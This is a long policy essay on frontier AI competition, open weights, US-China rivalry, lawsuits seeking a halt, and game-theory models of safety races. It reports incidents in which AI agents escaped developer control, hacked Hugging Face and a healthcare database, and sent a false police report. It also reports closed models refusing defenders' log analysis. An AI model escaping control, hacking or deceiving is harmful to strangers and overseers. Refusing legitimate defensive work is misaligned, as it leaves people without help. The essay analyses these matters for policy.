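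The principle therefore does not specify how large each step should be. In 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and it now cites that decision as an example of "outsized caution". According to The Decoder, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this and argues that the model's gradual release already followed iterative deployment. OpenAI also accepts that it may have to restrict some future systems to trusted users, or release only the tools those systems develop.

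### Open weights and the balance of power

The July letter in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had more than 270 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Meta and SpaceX. They argue that open weights free customers from dependence on one supplier, lower prices and let many researchers look for flaws. They also concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Open weights therefore conflict with iterative deployment, which depends on being able to pause a model or roll it back.

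An incident that month tested the signatories' claim about security. OpenAI's runaway agents, which ran on closed models, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models blocked its requests on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls the incident the most instructive in the debate because the attack did not involve open weights.

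Developers of closed models can fix part of this by giving defenders special access. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the developers of the Firefox web browser, who had early access to the company's Mythos Preview model, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. But fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Giving everyone the same model helps defenders only if they can install fixes before attackers exploit the flaws.

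Zuckerberg compares the situation to a courtroom, where someone who had the only superintelligent lawyer would win unfairly, but trials would become fairer if everyone had one. The comparison works best where attackers and defenders have similar tasks. In Anthropic's reply to the July letter, Amodei argues that biology may be different, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years to deliver. Zuckerberg answers that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. They may also have held back because the work requires so much skill, an obstacle that a capable model could remove.

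Critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business. Amodei says that the company has never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei shares the fear of concentrated power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. Open weights limit such power because a developer cannot cut off a customer who already has a copy. But very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, and each decides whether to publish the weights of its next one, as Meta's closed release in April shows.

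A free AI agent that runs on a company's own servers distributes even less power. Axios notes that Meta's policies let it train AI on nearly every interaction people have with its service, although Meta recently added an incognito mode. PPC Land found that Zuckerberg never mentions advertising, the source of most of Meta's revenue, in his 6,500-word essay.

Sacks instead relies on competition, arguing in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) that five major American companies competing on frontier models bring out the best in everyone. Five companies are harder to dominate than one, but ordinary people still have little say in what the companies build.

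### Who notices an unsafe product

Huang believes that caution and sales go together. At the White House in September, he said, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He also told the journalist Ezra Klein that laboratories unable to control their models should not ship them, and he supported outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

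A business that loses files because of an AI agent's error can see the fault and switch suppliers. When the harm falls on others, customers don't have the same reason to leave. Models that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use them. Neither losing customers nor a rule against releasing the models would have prevented the breach.

Huang's rule also leaves the judgement to the developer. In August he said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, which is compatible with his call for speed a month later. But a company may not recognise or admit the problem. Basu reports that the *New York Times* found OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacking began.

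Liability could make a developer pay for harm to strangers. Mills notes that President Trump and others point to civil or criminal penalties for companies that fail to make their products safe. Liability works when victims can identify the company and it can afford the damages. Open weights make the company harder to identify, because modified copies are hard to trace. In a large enough disaster, the company could not afford the damages. The swarm of agents that Amodei warns of could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, several times OpenAI's annual revenue.

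### The race with China

Sacks puts the American lead at six to nine months and says that "every month counts". In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building what a user sees on a website). Sacks responded that America was "tying itself in knots" with data centre bans and proposals for federal approval of models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

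Other measurements differ because they compare different things. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its overall capability index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the larger figure may be closer to the real gap.

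In early December 2026, the best open-weight models are still Chinese and still some months behind the leading American models. But the gap between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs increasingly keep their best models private, and American companies also have stronger unreleased models.

The United States has a much larger advantage in chips. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times more powerful than the best from China's Huawei, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

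If only America slowed down, its lead would shrink, though by less than Sacks implies. If China kept its pace, a three-month delay would cut a six-month lead to three months. The lead would shrink less to the extent that Chinese developers progress by distilling American models, because they would have fewer advances to copy. Safety tests that delay a release but not training would reduce the lead even less.

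Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, objects in *An open letter to David Sacks* that regulation does not explain how China got so close to the United States in AI. The framework that Trump created in June for showing models to the government before release was voluntary, so compulsory federal approval could not have held American developers back.

Anthropic uses the same China argument while asking for more regulation. *2028* says it is essential for America and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company fears that China's rulers would use powerful AI for repression and military advantage. It also says a close race would pressure developers on both sides to release models without proper safety measures.

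Anthropic and Nvidia disagree mainly over chip exports to China. Anthropic wants the government to block sales of advanced chips, while Huang has called such export controls a failure and Sacks supports a "pro-export" policy. Each company would benefit from its own position, since exports would bring Nvidia more customers and controls would weaken Anthropic's competitors. Amodei denies that his goal is to protect Anthropic from competition, and he opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open models, even though the ban would have provided that protection.

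Mishcon de Reya objects that Anthropic sells models for American government and defence work, so Anthropic's complaint is about the wrong state having powerful AI. The law firm says this may be correct as US policy but is not a safety argument. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* goes further and accuses Anthropic of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic's concern about repression is reasonable, but a lead makes AI safer only if developers are willing to give up some of it for careful work, and they won't be if they think every month matters too much to lose.

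The alternative is for countries to slow down together. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged American officials to discuss moderating the pace of AI development in September talks with China. Amodei includes global coordination in his plan, though he expects it to be difficult. He thinks limited cooperation to prevent AI-made biological weapons may be possible, because China would also be at risk.

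## The case that companies should not make this choice themselves

Anthropic and its faster-moving rivals disagree about how to build powerful AI, but they all decide for themselves what to build and when. Many outsiders object to this, for partly conflicting reasons. Some think the companies' warnings of catastrophe are largely self-serving. Others think the executives are sincere but have no right to take such risks on everyone's behalf. Still others believe the warnings and want development to stop.

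### What companies gain from warnings

A warning that AI could threaten humanity can work as an advertisement, because customers may assume that such a powerful system can also handle routine work such as accounting. It can also draw attention away from harms that people already suffer and encourage regulatory capture, in which an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to serve themselves.

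ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, links the companies' warnings that September to the approaching midterm elections and stock-market listings. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies seemed to want public approval and control over their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

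Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the talk of extinction was "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today". Her example was military AI, which already plays a part in killing people. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases against AI companies, similarly argues in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios express fear without pointing to realistic policies. But he accepts that AI agents can hack their way out of containment, because they have already done so. Such incidents are both present harms and evidence for the larger fear, so paying attention to one does not always mean neglecting the other.

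Opponents of regulation often raise the charge of regulatory capture. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. Suppose a law required tests costing $20 million for each new model. Anthropic takes in that much in under three hours at its third-quarter rate, but the cost could bankrupt a start-up. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small firms. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic supported, imposes its heaviest duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

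People who dismiss the warnings can also have interests. David Sacks, who blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down, is a venture capitalist. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the idea that safety warnings are a "psyop", but concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. Both sides have money behind them, so their motives are a poor guide to which is right.

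### Whether the warnings are sincere

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the hype, distraction and capture stories "clearly false". Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that independent experts are just as worried as company staff, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

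His evidence about the leaders is strong. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei did not work in technology, he took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence, and a 62-page record of it survives. In 2017, by then an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

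Sam Altman also warned of the danger early, writing in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. These statements make it unlikely that either man invented the danger to sell a product, though someone who sincerely believes a warning can still choose to repeat it when doing so is most profitable.

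Many employees are also worried, and they have less control over their company's marketing. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier companies had signed by July, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to start slowing down, so the request put little burden on their employers.

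### What the researcher survey can support

Alexander's main evidence of concern outside the companies is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. He reports that over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly lasting and severe way, and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

If over half answered 10% or more, the median answer was at least 10%. That is high but not far from earlier results. In the 2023 round of the same survey, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad, depending on the question's wording.

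The survey has weaknesses. Only about 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 took part, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, defends the method and blames some of the criticism on the group's own terse account of the 2022 round. Conference authors also include company employees. Alexander says most respondents were academics, but a figure that combines both groups cannot show that academics are "just as concerned" as company staff.

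The survey is still better evidence than his list of prominent individuals. The list includes Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, points out that almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, a network that grew up around online writing about reasoning and AI. When friends have read the same arguments, their agreement may not independently confirm the conclusion. A broad survey of conference authors reaches many people outside that network.

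### Sincere, true and profitable

In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Alexander that the warnings are more than marketing, but argues that the insiders' belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. Alexander argues about the danger itself in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), a reply to Pinker's case that AI might not be so dangerous.

The hacking incidents of 2026 are better evidence of danger than anyone's sincerity, because they show that AI agents can escape their developers' control and attack strangers. Those incidents still fall far short of human extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano, who founded a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human aims, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very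 near term". Researchers' estimates deserve some weight, but expertise in building AI does not imply skill in forecasting its effects on society.

Companies can also gain from warnings that are both sincere and true. Alexander is right that frightening the public would be a risky way to sell software, since it invites restrictions, and Anthropic told investors that its stance on safety could bring a political backlash. But the Associated Press report makes a narrower claim, that the companies are using public alarm to shape the rules and to look like the cautious choice before they sell shares. They could do this without planning it, because a sincere executive who wants regulation will naturally propose rules that their own company can meet.

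### Who has the authority to decide

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says. But Karpf objects that Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since it did not stop Anthropic from preparing to sell shares. Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

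Karpf's main example is the plan for embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who earned far less would eventually apply to work there, while those on similar pay would depend on the industry's funders. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's misleading accounts.

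Amodei's plan does include mandatory evaluation across the industry, so it would not rely on voluntary action forever. Karpf replies that Anthropic wants the government to require practices the company has already adopted. He prefers outside enforcement and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

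The objection applies whatever Anthropic's incentives are. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Even an executive with no shares and excellent judgement would be accepting that risk for billions of people who never agreed to it. The usual defence, that rivals will build the technology anyway, may be a reason to take part, but it does not give the participants authority over everyone else.

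Public opinion supports tighter control. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The results vary partly because each pollster worded the question differently. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the US government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

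In September, President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". Executives can therefore say that voters elected a government that favours speed. But no law requires a company to train its next model, so the company still has to justify that choice itself.

### The demand to stop

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He said many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff had, but they felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He called this "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

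Coxon also denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He said that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press had expressed fear to him in private. He was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He did not call for a permanent end to AI development.

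Anthropic's staff conceded much of this. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei published his call to slow the industry that same weekend. The resignation may have hastened it, but the hacking incidents and the employees' statement had already created pressure.

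Whether others should follow Coxon depends on what they could achieve by staying. Alexander, who defends the sincerity of the warnings, opposes a strategy he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", in which worried staff quit and alert the media and governments. He wants to keep open the option for careful companies to build dangerous AI as far ahead of their rivals as possible, then use the lead to make it safer. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answers in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is in practice the same as the openly nationalist case for speed, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate so that others don't build dangerous AI first. He claims only medium confidence.

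Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September. In November, protesters outside Anthropic demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would leave companies free to sell AI and improve it by other means. A broader halt would have less support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Researchers may be closer to the protesters. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

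### The lawsuit of 12 November

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, have asked a court to impose a halt. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a judge order a business to stop unlawful or unfair practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

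- recursive self-improvement
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs use the executives' warnings as evidence, and this part of their case would fail if the warnings were only hype. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman, Amodei, Musk and others on the danger, then adds that the "Defendants are not wrong". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. But companies have a legal reason to disclose every serious risk in a prospectus, so the statement does not show that Anthropic expects such a disaster.

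The case also rests on harm that has already happened. The complaint alleges that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had broken into an outside platform in July. It also alleges that AI agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are firmer evidence for a judge than a forecast, but they support a ban on careless testing more directly than a ban on all new frontier models.

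Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. The nonprofits must still persuade a judge that the practices are unlawful or unfair. The companies could answer that California's legislature chose in SB 53 to regulate frontier AI rather than ban it. An order would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, and would let one county judge make a decision of global importance.

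Elected officials have brought narrower cases. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight states sued to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A lawsuit with the opposite aim alleges that four companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. In mid-November, Florida's request was still pending and no court had ruled on the nonprofits' case.

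## Why competition could push safety down: models and an experiment

Much of the dispute over frontier developers depends on whether competition makes a company less careful. Economists and philosophers have studied this with game theory, a way of working out what competitors will do when each one's best choice depends on what the others choose. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own. Their models can show when a company would have a reason to neglect safety, but not whether any company is doing so.

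### A race between two companies

The best-known model of an AI race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in a journal in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that represents its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. If that team's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

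A team scores 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team scores 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds a rival winning. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is only 0.1 ahead, and their enmity is 0.5, meaning each values the other's success at half its own. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.9. Winning would be worth almost 0.9 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5, so the follower would cut its safety and win. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level to 0.2, which gives it a 20% chance of success. The follower would then have to go down to 0.1 to win, which would be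 worth 0.1. Letting the leader win is worth the same, half of 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by cutting its safety further. The leader wins the race, with an 80% chance of disaster.

If the leader is 0.4 ahead, it can keep its safety level at 0.8. To win, the follower would have to cut its own level to 0.4. Winning that way would be worth 0.4 to the follower, the same as letting the leader win, so it gains nothing by undercutting. The chance of disaster falls to 20%. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the companies' enmity rose to 1, the chance of disaster would be 60% even with the larger gap.

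Both Anthropic and its critics can find support here. A company with a long lead can be careful without falling behind, as Anthropic's defenders hope. But a newcomer that catches up with the leader makes the race closer and more dangerous, even if the newcomer would prefer to be careful.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to give up safety. However, teams in this model choose a safety level only once, so they cannot use what they know to reward or punish a rival.

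### What normally rewards safety

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they usually test their products thoroughly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, attribute this caution to customers, liability law and regulators, which make a company pay for much of the harm it causes. The three researchers, all then at OpenAI, expected these forces to be weaker in AI.

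Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is. Courts have difficulty with harms that many companies cause together, such as a loss of trust in online information. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and a company may move to a country with looser rules. Developers may also misjudge their own systems, and then even a strong incentive to be safe would not be enough.

If these forces are too weak, companies may still be able to cooperate by all maintaining an acceptable standard of safety. Suppose a company receives 3 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only it is careful, 4 if only it cuts corners, and 1 if both do. Cutting corners is better whatever the rival does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0, so trusting the rival to be careful makes no difference. If fines or lost customers reduce the reward for being the only one to cut corners from 4 to 2,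 being careful becomes the better choice when the company thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful too.

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation easier: more trust between companies, a smaller reward for cheating, a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, and a larger loss when everyone cuts corners. Evidence from two older industries is mixed on whether companies can arrange such cooperation themselves. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, perhaps because a government regulator can impose penalties on nuclear operators.

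### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their compute between customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research always gets 5%, and each company's total compute doubles every six months whatever it does.

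The danger in this model is that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and escapes their control. More capable systems and faster progress both increase the danger, but safety research reduces the danger from each. A year of safety research at the standard rate cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Slowing down gives companies time to learn before stronger systems arrive, but it also means spending longer with the systems they already have.

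Two forces make each company go faster than the three would choose together. A catastrophe caused by one of them would destroy the value of all three, but each counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. Gan calls this the hazard externality. The companies also compete for commercial leadership, a prize worth half of the industry's final value. A company that arrives a year before its two rivals, which arrive at the same time, has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

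Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly risk over the whole period, and a total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75% probability of catastrophe. If all three companies delay by one month, they lose only by receiving their money a month later, which reduces its value by 0.25%. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the total risk by at least 0.0025.

A company that delays alone loses the same 0.25%, plus about 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize. Its delay also reduces the risk by only a third as much, because the other two companies carry on. It will therefore delay only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total risk by at least three times 2.75%, or about 0.083. That is 33 times the reduction the companies would require if they decided together.

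| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, no reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
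| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures for three racing companies are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model calculates the other figures from these assumptions.

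The unlimited common rule nearly stops capability research. The companies still finish after 69 months because by then they have nearly 2,900 times the compute they started with. But even a rule that allowed at most a year's delay would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

The measured importance of the reward for arriving early depends on whether Gan removes it before or after the hazard externality. Removing the reward first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and the reward then accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, so neither has a fixed share. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the reward's average share across the two orders falls from 65% to 44%. The common rule still helps in that case, reducing the risk from 25% to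 about 4%.

### Restraint, publication and audits

If only one company in the model slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce the share of compute they use for research only from 50% to 35%. With one competitor effectively out of the race, each of the others has a better chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and relatively less to gain from a further head start. But they still race each other. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last either, because each could gain by speeding up again.

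This is a problem for any company that hopes to make the industry safer by slowing down alone. It can reduce the danger it creates, but its rivals have no reason to slow down too. To persuade them, it would need something the model leaves out, such as law, public opinion or customers who pay for safety.

Full publication works better. Gan imagines that every company immediately publishes its capabilities research, so that all of them work from the same knowledge. No company can then get ahead, which ends the contest. Each company's research also brings everyone closer to the danger and the reward in equal proportion, so each company weighs the two as the industry as a whole would. The companies therefore slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule, even without that rule.

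Gan calls this open source, but it goes much further than releasing an AI model's weights. A company that releases weights months after training has already had a head start, and it may never publish how it made the model. Full publication would also help criminals and foreign rivals. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, and the only danger it includes is an AI that escapes its developers' control, so the result does not show that publication would be safer overall.

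Safety audits do not slow the race if companies can still choose their own speed. Gan applies this to the White House accord of September 2026, in which six companies agreed to safety controls and audits but not to any limit on speed. If audits led every company to raise the share of its compute used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the companies would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, taking compute away from customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety research and a common rule on speed, it would fall to about 4%.

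The same thing happens if audits make safety research more productive. A 25% improvement would reduce the risk to 63% if the companies kept their speed, but they respond by going faster, so the risk falls only to 66%. Audits are still worth having in this model, since they reduce the risk in both cases. The companies continue to race because audits don't remove the reward for arriving first. The model doesn't cover how well auditors would find faults.

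### What Gan's results depend on

All of these numbers come from a scenario that Gan calls illustrative, and he did not estimate them from the behaviour of real companies. The model also stops working if the period at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or the probability of catastrophe is below about 12%, because no strength of contest would then lead the companies to spend half their compute on research. The direction of the results holds over a wide range of inputs, but the difference between 18 and 69 months would change with them.

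The model leaves out revenue from customers. Its companies care only about their value at the end of the period and whether they survive to collect it. In reality, Anthropic needs revenue to pay for its compute. Adding revenue could change the results in either direction. A better AI model attracts customers immediately, which gives companies another reason to hurry, but chips used for research cannot also serve paying customers. Revenue also matters to the supply of compute, which in the model keeps doubling even during years of almost no capability research, without anyone having to pay for it.

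Safety research also has to be productive. If the companies learned nothing about safety, slowing down would only prolong the danger, so racing companies would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. Gan also assumes that companies learn as much from a month of safety research at the start of the period as at the end. If Anthropic is right that researchers need the strongest models to study the most serious dangers, companies would learn less from a long early delay than Gan supposes, and the best time to slow down would be later, when they have more dangerous models to study.

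The common rule is not the best one for society either. It maximises the companies' own value, and leaves out both the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else and the benefits the public would lose through a delay.

### When companies can watch each other

The companies in Gan's model choose one pace and keep to it, but real companies can watch their rivals and respond, so they may be able to restrain each other without a formal rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. The leading company creates no danger as long as it stays within what safety research has made safe. If it goes further, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. Unlike Gan's model, this one includes profits earned along the way, so a company that pauses still has income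 to protect.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one example, a company at full speed increases its own profits at a rate of 2 and reduces its rival's at a rate of 1. The safe pace is half of full speed. If both companies slow to the safe pace, each gives up 0.5 in profit growth, because they also do less damage to each other. A company that slows alone gives up 1.

If the rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, both companies race, because they would lose more than they gained even if they slowed down together. If the rate is above 1, a company would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did, so a race at full speed cannot last. Between these values, each company will race if it expects the other to race, and can keep to the safe pace if it expects the other to do the same. At a rate of 0.9, for example, both would be better off if they both went slowly,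 but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

In this middle range, secrecy can prevent cooperation. Frontier developers use stronger models internally than they sell, so a rival may see progress only when a model is released. If the delay is six months, a company could secretly race for the whole time and gain a lead equal to three months of work at full speed. The longer the delay, the more tempting this becomes, and when the risk of disaster isn't too high, a long enough delay makes cooperation impossible.

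Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by tracking internal research. This benefit would be separate from finding faults in models. To provide it, the evaluators would have to tell competitors something about what they saw. Even complete openness would not guarantee cooperation, because racing remains an equilibrium for companies that expect each other to race.

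Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this result, but the teams in their model choose only once. A team that knows a rival is close can judge how much safety it must give up to win, and it has no later chance to respond to what the rival does. When companies interact repeatedly, information also lets them detect and respond to cheating, and the threat of a response can discourage it.

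Companies must also believe that their rivals are willing to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, studies companies that cannot restart once they stop and may suspect that a rival will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, the companies may stop at once or race until disaster comes. In that case, seeing quickly when a rival stops can do harm, because each company is tempted to wait for the other to go first. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but in this model their companies could still race even if both men were sincere.

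### Whether more competitors make it worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when more companies share the industry's resources, each devotes a larger share of its own to speed, so powerful AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

When enough companies compete, they keep racing even if they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would harm a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The familiar argument that others will build it anyway is correct here for each company, but all of them end up worse off when they act on it.

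The model also offers an explanation for why some executives ask governments to regulate their companies. A rule that binds every company frees them all from the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. Executives could therefore sincerely want regulation out of self-interest, without trying to keep out smaller competitors.

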